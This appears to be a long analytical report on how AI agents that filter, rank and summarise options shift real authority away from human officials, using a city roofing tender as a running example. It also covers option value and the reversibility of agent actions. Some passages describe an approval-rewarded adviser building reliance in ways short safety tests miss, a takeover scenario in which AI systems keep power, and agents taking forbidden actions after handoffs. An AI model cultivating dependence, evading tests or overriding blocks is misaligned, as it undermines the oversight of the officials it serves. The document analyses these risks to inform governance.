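In their model, close supervision can also backfire, because a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule it puts in less effort. If the cost of effort is $be^2/2$, for example, the subordinate chooses $e = 1 - E$. If $\alpha = 0.9$ and we ignore the boss's research costs, a boss who never investigates gets $0.9B$, one who is informed half the time gets $0.725B$, and one who is always informed gets $B$, so partial supervision is worse than none here. This seems a much weaker reason to leave an AI agent alone, since software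 doesn't usually work less hard because someone might reject its answer. Without that loss of effort, the main drawback of a better-informed official is the time the official spends getting informed.

### Control of the agenda

Knowing more does not always restore control. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed votes in which one body proposes a level of spending and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back level set by law takes effect. The proposer, such as a school superintendent, wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

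Suppose a committee of three must approve the budget for the roof. Its members would ideally spend 60, 100 and 130 thousand, and each prefers whichever amount is closer to their ideal. If they reject the proposal, the city patches the roof for 40 thousand. The member who wants 100 will accept anything up to 160, which is as far above 100 as 40 is below it. The member who wants 60 will accept up to 80, and the one who wants 130 up to 220. The proposer needs two votes, so it asks for 160 and gets it, though a majority would have preferred 100.

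| Fall-back if the committee says no | Highest budget the proposer can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 40 | 160 |
| 90 | 110 |
| 110 | 110 (no increase passes) |

The worse the outcome for voters if they reject a proposal, the more the proposer gets. Romer and Rosenthal reach a conclusion that seems odd: most voters may be better off if the proposer can levy some tax without their consent, because they then lose less by voting no.

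Everyone on the committee is fully informed in this model, so reading the file more carefully would change nothing. The power to amend the proposal or ask for another one would help. An official who can choose freely among twelve bids has that power, but loses it if the screen offers only "approve bid 1" or "reopen the tender". Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's proposer, the agent can also change the fall-back. Once it has sent 28 rejection notices, reopening the tender is slower and less attractive, so the official has more reason to approve the bid on the screen.

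The model assumes a single vote, complete certainty and a proposer with something to gain. An agent with no stake in the price of roofs won't push the price to the limit on purpose. Later work examined whether voters can defend themselves by planning ahead when an agenda has several rounds. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, many theorists thought that such strategic voting greatly reduces the agenda setter's power, but they had considered only one special type of agenda. The setter has more influence under the wider range of agendas that parliaments allow, even if everyone votes strategically.

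### Counting who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report published in April by the research organisation RAND, extends this kind of analysis to whole institutions. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Its main concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves.

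The report proposes three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership. A three-person city committee that decides by majority has three minimal coalitions of two people each. If the city gives one of the seats to an AI system, the minimal size is still two, but two of the three minimal coalitions now include the AI system. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. If the city instead abolishes two seats and lets the remaining person decide, the minimal size falls to one. This is human disenfranchisement, which also occurs when an institution fully automates a decision that people used to make.

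Their third pathway is agenda control, where an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes this as the subtlest of the three, since people don't know about the options they never saw. The metrics can also miss it. If the agent has no seat but the three members may vote only for bids on its shortlist, a count of coalitions over the shortlist gives the same result as before. If the count covers all 40 bids, the agent belongs to every minimal coalition, because no two members can secure a bid that it has dropped, and each coalition has three members instead of two. Anyone who uses these metrics on a workflow should therefore start from the options that existed before the first filter.

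The model treats decisions as collective and assumes that an analyst can tell which groups are decisive. That is easy for a committee with written voting rules, but much harder when an official approves nearly everything. On paper the official decides alone, but the agent may hold what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. The metrics show this only if the analyst counts the agent as an effective member of the decisive group.

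Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state for the loss of agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A city whose mayor decided everything would also meet that condition, so whether it is alarming depends on who is in the coalition. In the interview, Boudreaux says that people might be unable to get out of such a state because AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. These predictions are plausible, but the mathematics of coalitions can't confirm them.

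### How often people depart from what an AI system puts first

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, as one warning sign. A low rate is hard to interpret by itself, because people should rarely override a good adviser. Experiments can separate agreement from deference by making the recommendations arbitrary.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 occupations. It analyses 1,526 of their decisions. For each decision, a participant saw five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two applicants were White and two shared another race or ethnicity (Asian, Black or Hispanic). These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Since participants had to pick three, they nearly always favoured one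 of the two groups. The AI recommendations were simulated, so the researchers could control how biased they were.

For high-status jobs, participants without recommendations favoured the White applicants 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only White applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White applicants. When the bias was milder, modelled on how real language models ranked similar résumés, participants copied it almost exactly, favouring White applicants 75% of the time when the AI did so about 74% of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White applicants for high-status jobs.

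The AI determined most of the outcomes, even though it foreclosed nothing under the definition used for the roofing bids. All five résumés were on the screen, and participants could pick any three.

But participants lost nothing by deferring to the AI, because they were choosing between equally good applicants and the simulated AI never recommended the unqualified one. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people would follow an AI system to a visibly bad choice. It does suggest that an official facing several decent bids will usually take the one the agent recommends, and in those cases the agent's biases can build up unnoticed over many decisions.

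Order alone has a smaller effect. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked 142 people to shortlist one or three candidates from ranked lists of 10 or 20, and collected more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes. Candidates from the bottom half of the list made up 31% of choices when the candidates were similar and 18% when they differed a lot. Part of the preference for higher-ranked candidates reflects merit, since better candidates tended to rank higher. In a clearer test, which used the same candidates in different orders, non-European candidates were 22% less likely to make the shortlist when the order favoured European candidates, and the gap was 1% when it favoured non-European ones.

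The layout also mattered. Participants picked from the bottom half 27% of the time when they could see full profiles at once, and 22% when they had to click for details. Telling them that an AI had selected the list made no significant difference. So the city would probably gain more from showing all twelve bids in full than from labelling them as AI-ranked. Evidence from live platforms is harder to interpret. On a platform for short-term jobs, *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the top one. But the platform had not randomised the order, so the lower items may have been worse.

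Order still matters when the downstream chooser is another AI agent, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that moving a hotel from first to fifth place lowered its chance of being recommended by 3.7 points, averaged over several models. For one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, being first added about 26 points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shopping agents chose the product they saw first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when they had little else to base the choice on. Replacing the human with an AI agent doesn't necessarily make position bias worse. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found a stronger bias among people than among AI agents when both picked songs from randomly ordered lists. An agent's bias is also easier to remove, since one can run it again with the list reversed.

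An AI system may even affect a choice without recommending anything. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take either box B alone or both boxes A and B. The researchers told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box A always held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if the prediction was "only B" and nothing if it was "both". Participants chose without knowing the prediction, and their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid one dollar more than taking only B.

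In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the guaranteed dollar with the AI prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, with 601 people, 42 to 45% gave it up with the AI and 15% without. Across both studies, the AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

These people weren't necessarily confused. If a predictor is right with probability $p$, taking only B earns $3p$ on average and taking both earns $1 + 3(1 - p)$, so taking only B earns more when $p$ is above two thirds. Some philosophers think this is a good reason to take one box. However, participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which is too low for that argument to work. The effect isn't specific to AI either. In a third study, which used everyday scenarios such as a job interview, 27% gave up the sure gain after an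 AI prediction and 37% after a human expert's. These results give the official some reason to avoid a message such as "you will probably choose bid 3", but the evidence is only indirect because the experiment did not test a prediction that people could see.

Each of these experiments lasted minutes, whereas an official may use the same agent for years. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how reliance could grow over that time. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. Then

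$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1 - \varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how much each message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.02$, an official who starts by following 10% of the advice follows 57% after twenty rounds and eventually about 71%. At every step the official is free to ignore the agent. Yet as $\varepsilon$ rises, the outcome that the official can guarantee whatever the agent says gets worse or at best stays the same.

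Oberman also proves that a sufficiently patient adviser, rewarded for approval in each round, will put effort into building reliance. In one example, the adviser's best strategy is to answer plainly in sessions of fifteen rounds but to build reliance in sessions of sixteen. A safety test on short sessions would miss this. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive.

The model leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. An official who treats the ranking as one more piece of evidence does the same and may lose little. Finding out how many officials do this requires observing them.

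### What gets lost between one summary and the next

So far the official has at least had an accurate account of the twelve bids. In a longer workflow, the agent that writes the final paragraphs may have seen only a previous agent's summary of the bids.

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (August 2026) tested how handoffs between agents affect facts that matter for a decision. They used 100 simulated cases in which a bank must check a new customer's identity and the risk of money laundering. They compared a single agent that did everything with a pipeline of three agents for intake, research and decision, each of which saw only the previous one's summary. In a third arrangement, a coordinator sent tasks to specialised agents and received written reports. Nearly all of the 626 runs used two models. In the hardest cases a fact had to cross two handoffs, and they counted how often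 a fact that some agent had found was missing from every summary along the way.

| Facts found and then lost | Single agent | Pipeline | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's zeros follow from its design, because it never hands anything over. With the weaker model, the coordinator's team found 26 facts but kept only 4, while the single agent found 16 and kept them all. The losses also led to both missed and false alarms. The bank missed an alarm when the summary left out a hidden owner of the customer's company, and raised a false one when the summary left out that a customer who shared a politician's name had a different birth date and nationality.

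These are small counts from old models, which handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, gives a reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem, though the second row might suggest they will. Liu tested six newer models on 56 small text games with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In a second setup, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, which was long enough to state all the rules. The chain of eight finished about where the single agent had been after four rounds. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history. Stronger models lost nothing on easy games and lost more on harder ones.

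Liu found that the loss vanished when each new agent received the full record of earlier rounds, so changing agents did no harm in itself. When the agents still received only a 300-character note, but its writer could consult the full record, the two strongest models recovered 70 to 82% of the loss. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries. An early agent leaves out a detail that only later proves important, and by then no agent has it. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured list made little difference.

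The agent that writes the city's final twelve paragraphs should therefore work from the original bids instead of an earlier agent's notes. An agent that checks paperwork has no reason to mention a contractor's odd delivery date if the date matters only in combination with the school's exam timetable.

A summary can also mention a fact without making clear that it blocks an action, as with the uninsured contractor whose bid looks open. In all 1,296 runs reported in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, a reviewing agent had correctly spotted a blocking condition, such as a missing approval. After several rounds of compression, 97% of the handoffs no longer presented the condition as binding, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 32% of runs. When the handoff instead treated the problem as someone else's job, fewer handoffs failed to present the condition as binding (77%), but 61% of runs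 ended in the forbidden action. In the contractor example, this riskier wording might be "Insurance to be confirmed by the legal team."

Restoring the full statement of what was blocked, why, who could lift the block and what to do meanwhile cut forbidden actions from 85% to zero. An instruction to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6% but left the handoffs faulty. A city that looked only at final actions would think its summaries were fine until someone used them without that instruction.

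A fair test of summaries has to count their benefits too. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) separates the information that a summary loses from the advantage of giving the next agent less to read, since agents can make more errors as their working text grows. The same trade-off applies to the official, who cannot read 40 bids in an afternoon. Linking every paragraph of the summary to the original bid keeps most of that advantage and lets the official recover a missing detail, if there is still time to open the file.

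### When the law treats an earlier step as the decision

European law has had to decide which stage of such a process counts as the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation might hope to avoid the article by having an employee sign off on each case, so that no decision is solely automated.

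In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. When a woman who had been unable to get a loan asked about her score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal how it weighted the information. It argued that it only informs its clients, who make the decisions themselves. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

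The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because a bank usually can't explain a score that someone else calculated, and the agency would owe no explanation if it hadn't made a decision. So the Court looked at who had real authority, much as Aghion and Tirole would. It did not say how strong the reliance has to be. The 90% agreement in Wilson and colleagues' most biased condition seems strong enough to qualify, but an effect of a few points from a bid's place in a list does not.

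Article 22 protects the person the decision is about, and it covers only natural persons, so a self-employed roofer might be able to invoke it but a roofing company could not. It does not protect the official, even though the official may have lost control of the choice.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to protecting the official. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. The high-risk category includes systems that filter job applications, as Fabris and colleagues note. But a system that would otherwise fall in this category is exempt from these duties if it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. Much of the evidence above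 suggests that preparatory work often influences the outcome, so this exemption should be hard for developers to use.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. It is worth checking which text and date are in force before relying on either article.

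Even when it applies, Article 14 doesn't expressly require a system to show the overseer the options the system has left out. An official can override a ranking of twelve bids without learning about the other 28. Choosing a contractor for a school roof is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the city would have to write its own rules on what the agent must show the official and how early.

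## Option value: what it is worth to leave a choice open

How long the agent should hold back its rejection notices depends on what the official will learn in the meantime. If a survey of the school is due next month, it may show that a bid that looks second-best today is the right one. In the 1970s, economists worked out what it is worth to keep such an option open, mostly for decisions about land.

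### Irreversible acts and information on its way

The argument goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to Claude Henry, who published a similar result in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for a planner who can either develop a tract of land now or preserve it for the time being and decide again later. It rests on four premises:

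- Development is irreversible and preservation is not. Land that the planner develops now stays developed, but the planner can still develop preserved land later.
- Nobody knows yet what the land will be worth later, at least in one of the two uses.
- The missing information arrives before the later decision, whatever the planner does now.
- Whoever makes the later decision can act on that information.

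Write $B_1(1)$ for the immediate benefit of developing and $B_1(0)$ for that of preserving. Let $B_2(1, \theta)$ and $B_2(0, \theta)$ be the later benefits, which depend on an unknown fact $\theta$. Developing now is worth $B_1(1) + E[B_2(1, \theta)]$, where $E$ is the average over what $\theta$ might be. Waiting is worth

$$B_1(0) + E\big[\max\{B_2(0, \theta),\, B_2(1, \theta)\}\big],$$

because the planner will know $\theta$ before choosing. A planner who forgets that information is coming would replace the second term with $\max\{E[B_2(0, \theta)],\, E[B_2(1, \theta)]\}$, the better of the two averages. That figure is never higher and often lower, since a choice made with knowledge of $\theta$ is at least as good, for every $\theta$, as one fixed beforehand. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts used the lower figure, himself included.

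The gap between the two figures is the quasi-option value. Because of it, a planner can be right to delay a project whose expected benefits exceed its costs. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

Suppose the official can wait for a survey that will show whether the school has need X (probability 0.6) or need Y (probability 0.4). The two serious bids offer design A and design B. Their values to the city, in tens of thousands, are as follows.

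| | Need X (0.6) | Need Y (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A now | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Commit to B now | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Choose after the survey | 10 | 9 | 9.6 |

Keeping both designs open is worth up to $9.6 - 6.8 = 2.8$ in delay or expense. If the agent sends design B's contractor a rejection notice before the survey, the city loses that 2.8 on average, and if it rejects design A instead, the city loses 3.6. After an early rejection of B, there is still a 60% chance that the survey will favour A, so someone who judges the agent by how the roof turned out will usually conclude that the notice did no harm, even though it lowered the project's expected value.

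Keeping the choice open is worth nothing if there is no survey or if its results arrive after the contract is signed, because waiting then gives the city 6.8 at best. It is also worth nothing if the survey can't change the decision, as would happen if design A were worth 9.5 under need Y and the official would pick it whatever the survey found. An agent also achieves very little by keeping options open for someone with little real discretion. If the official acts on the survey only one time in five and otherwise approves the agent's first choice, design A, the value of keeping the choice open falls from 2.8 to 0.56.

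People seem to respond to the prospect of information roughly as the theory predicts. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support in a laboratory experiment for Henry's result that someone who expects to learn more will take a less irreversible position today.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. Choices of degree are harder. A firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards, may buy more machines or fewer if it expects to learn the price, depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines. Some economists took cases like this as evidence that the effect often fails. Narain and colleagues instead measure how far a first step is from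 the most flexible one available, which need not be the smallest. On that measure, they find that the effect holds widely, with two exceptions that they consider special and probably unimportant in practice. Their point about flexibility is useful for agents because doing nothing isn't always the most flexible choice. An agent that never orders the survey has ruled out no bids, but it has left the official with less information for choosing among them.

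### Two quantities with nearly the same name

Economists who study investment use "option value" in their own sense, which Dixit and Pindyck popularized in a 1994 book. They compare an opportunity to invest to a financial option, the right to buy a share later at a set price. A firm that invests irreversibly gives up its right to wait, and it should count the value of that right as part of the investment's cost.

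Fisher claimed that the Dixit-Pindyck option value was the same as quasi-option value, but Mensink and Requate (2005) showed in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* that the two differ. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value, which is the value of new information, and the gain or loss from postponement itself. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, described quasi-option value as the value of learning if one postpones, and the Dixit-Pindyck value as the net value of postponing if one will learn.

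When waiting is free, the quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value both equal 2.8 in the roof example. Suppose instead that the city must spend 1 on tarpaulins while it waits. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting and using the survey and waiting and ignoring it. The city buys tarpaulins in both cases, so this value is still $8.6 - 5.8 = 2.8$. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference between the best the city can do if it may wait and the best it can do if it must decide today, which is $8.6 - 6.8 = 1.8$. If the tarpaulins cost 3, waiting yields only 6.6, and the city should sign for design A at once. The Dixit-Pindyck value is then zero because the city would not use the right to wait, but the quasi-option value is still 2.8.

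Fisher's proof went wrong when he cancelled the first-period benefits as identical on both sides of the comparison. A planner who expects to learn may wait while one who doesn't may act at once, in which case the loss from waiting appears on only one side.

An agent that reports a large quasi-option value has therefore not yet shown that the official should wait. Traeger thinks the Dixit-Pindyck value is the more straightforward decision rule, and that the quasi-option approach is better for seeing the trade-offs. Seeing the trade-offs matters more in a workflow, because the official may know what the survey could change while the agent knows when the bids expire and what tarpaulins cost. Definitions also differ between publications, which matters when comparing their figures. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for how much more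 waiting is worth than the best immediate commitment, which would be 1.8 in the tarpaulin case.

Few studies have measured how large these values are in practice, and their results disagree. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that the prospect of learning justified preserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. However, Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, and estimated that giving up a year of learning accounted for more than 75% of what people would pay. For the city, the Costa Rican result suggests that if the agent has badly misjudged what design B is worth, correcting that may help more than waiting.

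### A chooser who is unsure of their own tastes

In the survey example, the official doesn't know a fact about the building. They may also be unsure what they will want, because parents at next week's meeting might persuade them to put low noise above low price.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how such a person ranks menus from which they will choose later. In standard theory, a menu is as good as its best option, so combining two menus is never better than having the better of the two. Kreps allowed the combined menu to be strictly better. His axioms are:

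- The person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are transitive.
- A menu is at least as good as any part of it, so extra options never hurt.
- If adding some options to a menu brings no improvement, adding them still brings none after the menu has grown in other ways.

The theorem is that a person's ranking of menus satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a finite list $S$ of possible future tastes, and a number $U(x, s)$ for each option $x$ and taste $s$, such that the person ranks each menu $A$ by

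$$V(A) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{x \in A} U(x, s).$$

The person values the menu today as if they will later discover their taste and pick the best option for it, adding up the results across tastes. The numbers $U(x, s)$ already include how likely each taste is. If X and Y in the roof example are tastes instead of facts about the building, the formula gives 6.8 for design A alone, 6.0 for B alone and 9.6 for a menu with both.

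The third axiom follows from the formula. If new options add nothing to the sum, they are not strictly best under any taste on the list, and adding more options to the menu cannot make them best. The axiom fails for options that are useful only together, like the roofer and the scaffolding firm, because the scaffolding firm adds nothing to the file until the roofer's bid is in it. Treating the pair as one option solves this problem.

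Effective freedom also uses a list of possible preferences, but it leaves many pairs of menus unranked. Kreps's sum ranks every pair, because a large gain under one taste can outweigh a small loss under another. However, someone has to supply the weights, and the theorem doesn't determine them. A taste that is likely but matters little can contribute the same numbers as one that is unlikely but matters a lot, so an official's preferences among menus don't reveal how probable the official thinks each taste is.

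### When the agent is unsure what the official wants

An agent that acts for someone else, its principal, faces the same calculation, except that the principal may know what they want while the agent is unsure. The agent can learn by asking the principal or by watching what they do.

AI researchers model this as an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes it as a two-player game in which a user and an assistant act in the same environment and share a goal, but the assistant starts out uncertain what that goal is. Because the assistant has no separate interest, it gains from finding out what the user wants.

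*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares this with a common alternative in which an agent first learns a person's preferences and then acts on its best estimate. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and can't answer questions, and it doesn't know which filling she wants. An agent that must finish learning before it starts cooking has to guess or wait. The assistive agent makes the crust, which every pie needs, and leaves the filling until she is back and it can ask her.

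The agent compares the value of each plan, including plans of the form "do this now, ask, then do what the person prefers", so nobody has to program it to be patient. It loses nothing by taking a step early if the step helps under every likely preference. When a step would help under some preferences and do damage under others, waiting is better if the answer will come in time and the delay does little harm. If the person were never coming home, the same agent would choose the filling she was most likely to enjoy and bake the pie.

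For the school roof, the agent can check insurance certificates, ask contractors for missing drawings and commission a general survey of the building without narrowing the choice of bid. Sending 28 rejection notices does narrow it. So does booking a surveyor to check only the method in the top-ranked bid, because the later information will then cover only the agent's own guess. A survey that covers both designs might cost a little more and would preserve most of the 2.8.

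A step can be useful whatever the official prefers and still close off options, for instance by using up the budget or the one free week in the school calendar. The agent has to check which options each early step leaves open, as well as whether the official would welcome the step.

Answering an agent's questions also takes a person time and effort. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) models the effort of evaluating each proposal, which earlier work on assistance left out, and its method chooses proposals partly by how easy they are to judge. An official can answer "is noise during lessons a concern?" in seconds, while "which of these two 60-page bids do you prefer?" could take the afternoon. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning methods for assistants that see only what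 the person does. It assumes that the same two players interact many times, so it suits an agent that handles an official's purchases every week better than one that handles the purchase of a single roof.

### What waiting costs

Keeping the choice open is worth at most 2.8 to the city, and the damage from waiting can easily exceed that. If leaks do damage worth 1 each week, waiting two weeks for the survey is worthwhile, since it leaves 7.6, but waiting three weeks is not, since it leaves 6.6. Some of that damage, such as a collapsed ceiling, may itself be irreversible. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where delay avoids irreversible spending on controls that may prove unnecessary but allows irreversible warming. When acting and waiting both close options, irreversibility alone doesn't favour either.

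Heyes and Kapur (2023), in *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible*, show how the cost of delay enters the decision. A project brings benefits $\tau$ now and $\eta$ later, but it destroys a natural resource that is worth $\omega$ with probability $\pi$ and nothing otherwise. A planner who must decide today should go ahead if $\pi \leq (\tau + \eta)/\omega$. A planner who can wait and learn what the resource is worth should go ahead today only if

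$$\pi \leq \frac{\tau}{\omega - \eta}.$$

With $\tau = 2$, $\eta = 4$ and $\omega = 10$, the project looks good on average up to a limit of 60%, but the limit for going ahead at once is about 33%. Between these limits, the planner should wait. By waiting, the planner loses $\tau$, the benefit of the first period. If $\tau$ rises to 4, the limit for going ahead at once doubles to about 67%.

This is the standard result for one project. Heyes and Kapur mainly study what happens when there are many. In their model, a new project arrives each period, the planner can carry out only a limited number at a time, and a project expires if nobody acts on it within two periods. A postponed project then competes with newer ones, so the planner may never find it worthwhile to return to it, or may return to it and delay something more urgent. This gives the planner a reason to decide early, which Heyes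 and Kapur call "keeping the desk clear". The reason is stronger when future projects are likely to be important, and weaker when those projects would gain a lot from delay.

If a city has agents handle many of its purchases, and each agent leaves its decision open until the official knows more, the official ends up with all the decisions at once. Suppose waiting for the roof survey delays a boiler replacement at another school, at a cost of 3. Waiting is then a mistake, but an agent that has only the roof file will calculate a gain of 2.8 and recommend waiting.

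Options can also disappear while the official waits. If the chance that both contractors withdraw together and leave the city with nothing exceeds about 29%, waiting is worse than signing for design A. The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues more generally that delay can gradually reduce the benefits of an action or cause one to miss the best moment for it. Delay is better than acting now only if one expects to be better informed later or expects the action itself to improve. Waiting can also harm other people. A roofing firm that is waiting for an answer has to keep a crew free, so 28 firms may prefer a prompt rejection to a month of uncertainty. The city could spare some of them the wait by immediately rejecting any bid that the survey could not favour.

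Commitment can also have value. A contractor may offer a discount for signing today, and the city should take it if it is worth more than 2.8. Some contractors will order materials or turn down other work only for a customer who can't back out. An official may even want fewer options, for instance so that colleagues can't press them into taking the cheapest bid. Kreps's second axiom, that extra options never hurt, rules this out. It also leaves out the effort of choosing from a long menu.

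The case for holding back also assumes that waiting can bring information. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers situations in which the decision maker can learn only by making an irreversible commitment, with the release of genetically modified organisms as the example. The reason to hold back can then disappear. If the only way to find out whether the roof timbers are rotten is to strip off the old roof, the official could wait for years and know no more. Stripping a small corner first would reveal something while committing the official to much less. The agent should look for a limited step like this before recommending a large commitment.

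### When the agent's forecast is wrong

Every figure so far depends on the probability of each need and on how much the survey will reveal, and an upstream agent usually has to estimate both. The table shows how the value of leaving the choice open changes with the probability of need X.

| Probability of need X | Commit to A | Commit to B | Choose after the survey | Value of openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
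| 0.95 | 9.6 | 4.25 | 9.95 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 0.6 |

Keeping the choice open is worth most when the agent is close to undecided between the designs. An agent that is 95% sure of need X will commit to design A to avoid a waiting cost of 1. If the true probability of X is 60%, committing costs the city 1.8 on average. An overconfident agent therefore closes options too early, and it will see no reason to ask because it is almost certain of the answer.

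An agent can also overestimate how much the survey will help. If the survey identifies the true need 80% of the time, whichever need it is, waiting is worth 8.32, and keeping the choice open is worth only 1.52. If the survey is right less than about 56% of the time, the official should choose design A whatever the result. An agent that treats every future report as conclusive will recommend delays that gain the city nothing.

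Neither calculation covers a result that the agent never imagined. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the surveyor finds asbestos, which would make designs A and B worthless and a third bid, C, worth 8. Keeping C open is worth 5% of 8, or 0.4. An agent that considers only the needs X and Y will value keeping C open at zero and reject the bid, because C isn't the best choice for either need. The agent doesn't need a precise forecast to justify holding back the rejection notice, because leaving the bid open has almost no downside for the city until C's contractor needs an answer.

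## Actions that trigger other systems, and whether they can be undone

If an agent screening 40 bids for a city emails rejection notices to 28 contractors, deleting the emails from its sent folder a minute later does not restore the bids. The contractors have read the notices, and by evening some have promised their crews to other customers. If a city official wants one of the rejected bids on Friday, the city has to ask the contractor to come back, and the contractor may refuse or raise the price.

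Undoing an action can mean restoring the earlier state or compensating for the change. Restoring puts things back exactly as they were, as when the agent moves a bid back out of an archive folder. Compensating means taking a further step that leaves matters acceptable but not identical, as when the city cancels the surveyor and pays a fee. Neither can undo a disclosure, because no later step can make a contractor forget that the city turned it down. A follow-up email may win the contractor back, but that only repairs a consequence of the notice.

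Programmers have used compensation for decades. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces it to sagas, which split a long database transaction into smaller ones and pair each with an operation that cancels its effects. Agents often act on things that have no such operation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that external effects often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't own what it changed. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back an action. Compensation also doesn't erase the original action. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which tests how agents accidentally repeat actions, counts a refunded double charge as a double charge because the customer did pay twice.

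### Five classes and three conditions

In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes that software can check before an agent acts. The roofing examples are not from their paper.

| Class | What recovery takes | Roofing example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a bid | Act |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration | Moving a bid to an archive folder | Act, then notify |
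| R2, compensable | A known further step at a bounded cost | Booking a surveyor who charges a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Recording a rejection that only a committee can lift | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Emailing a rejection notice | Never act alone |

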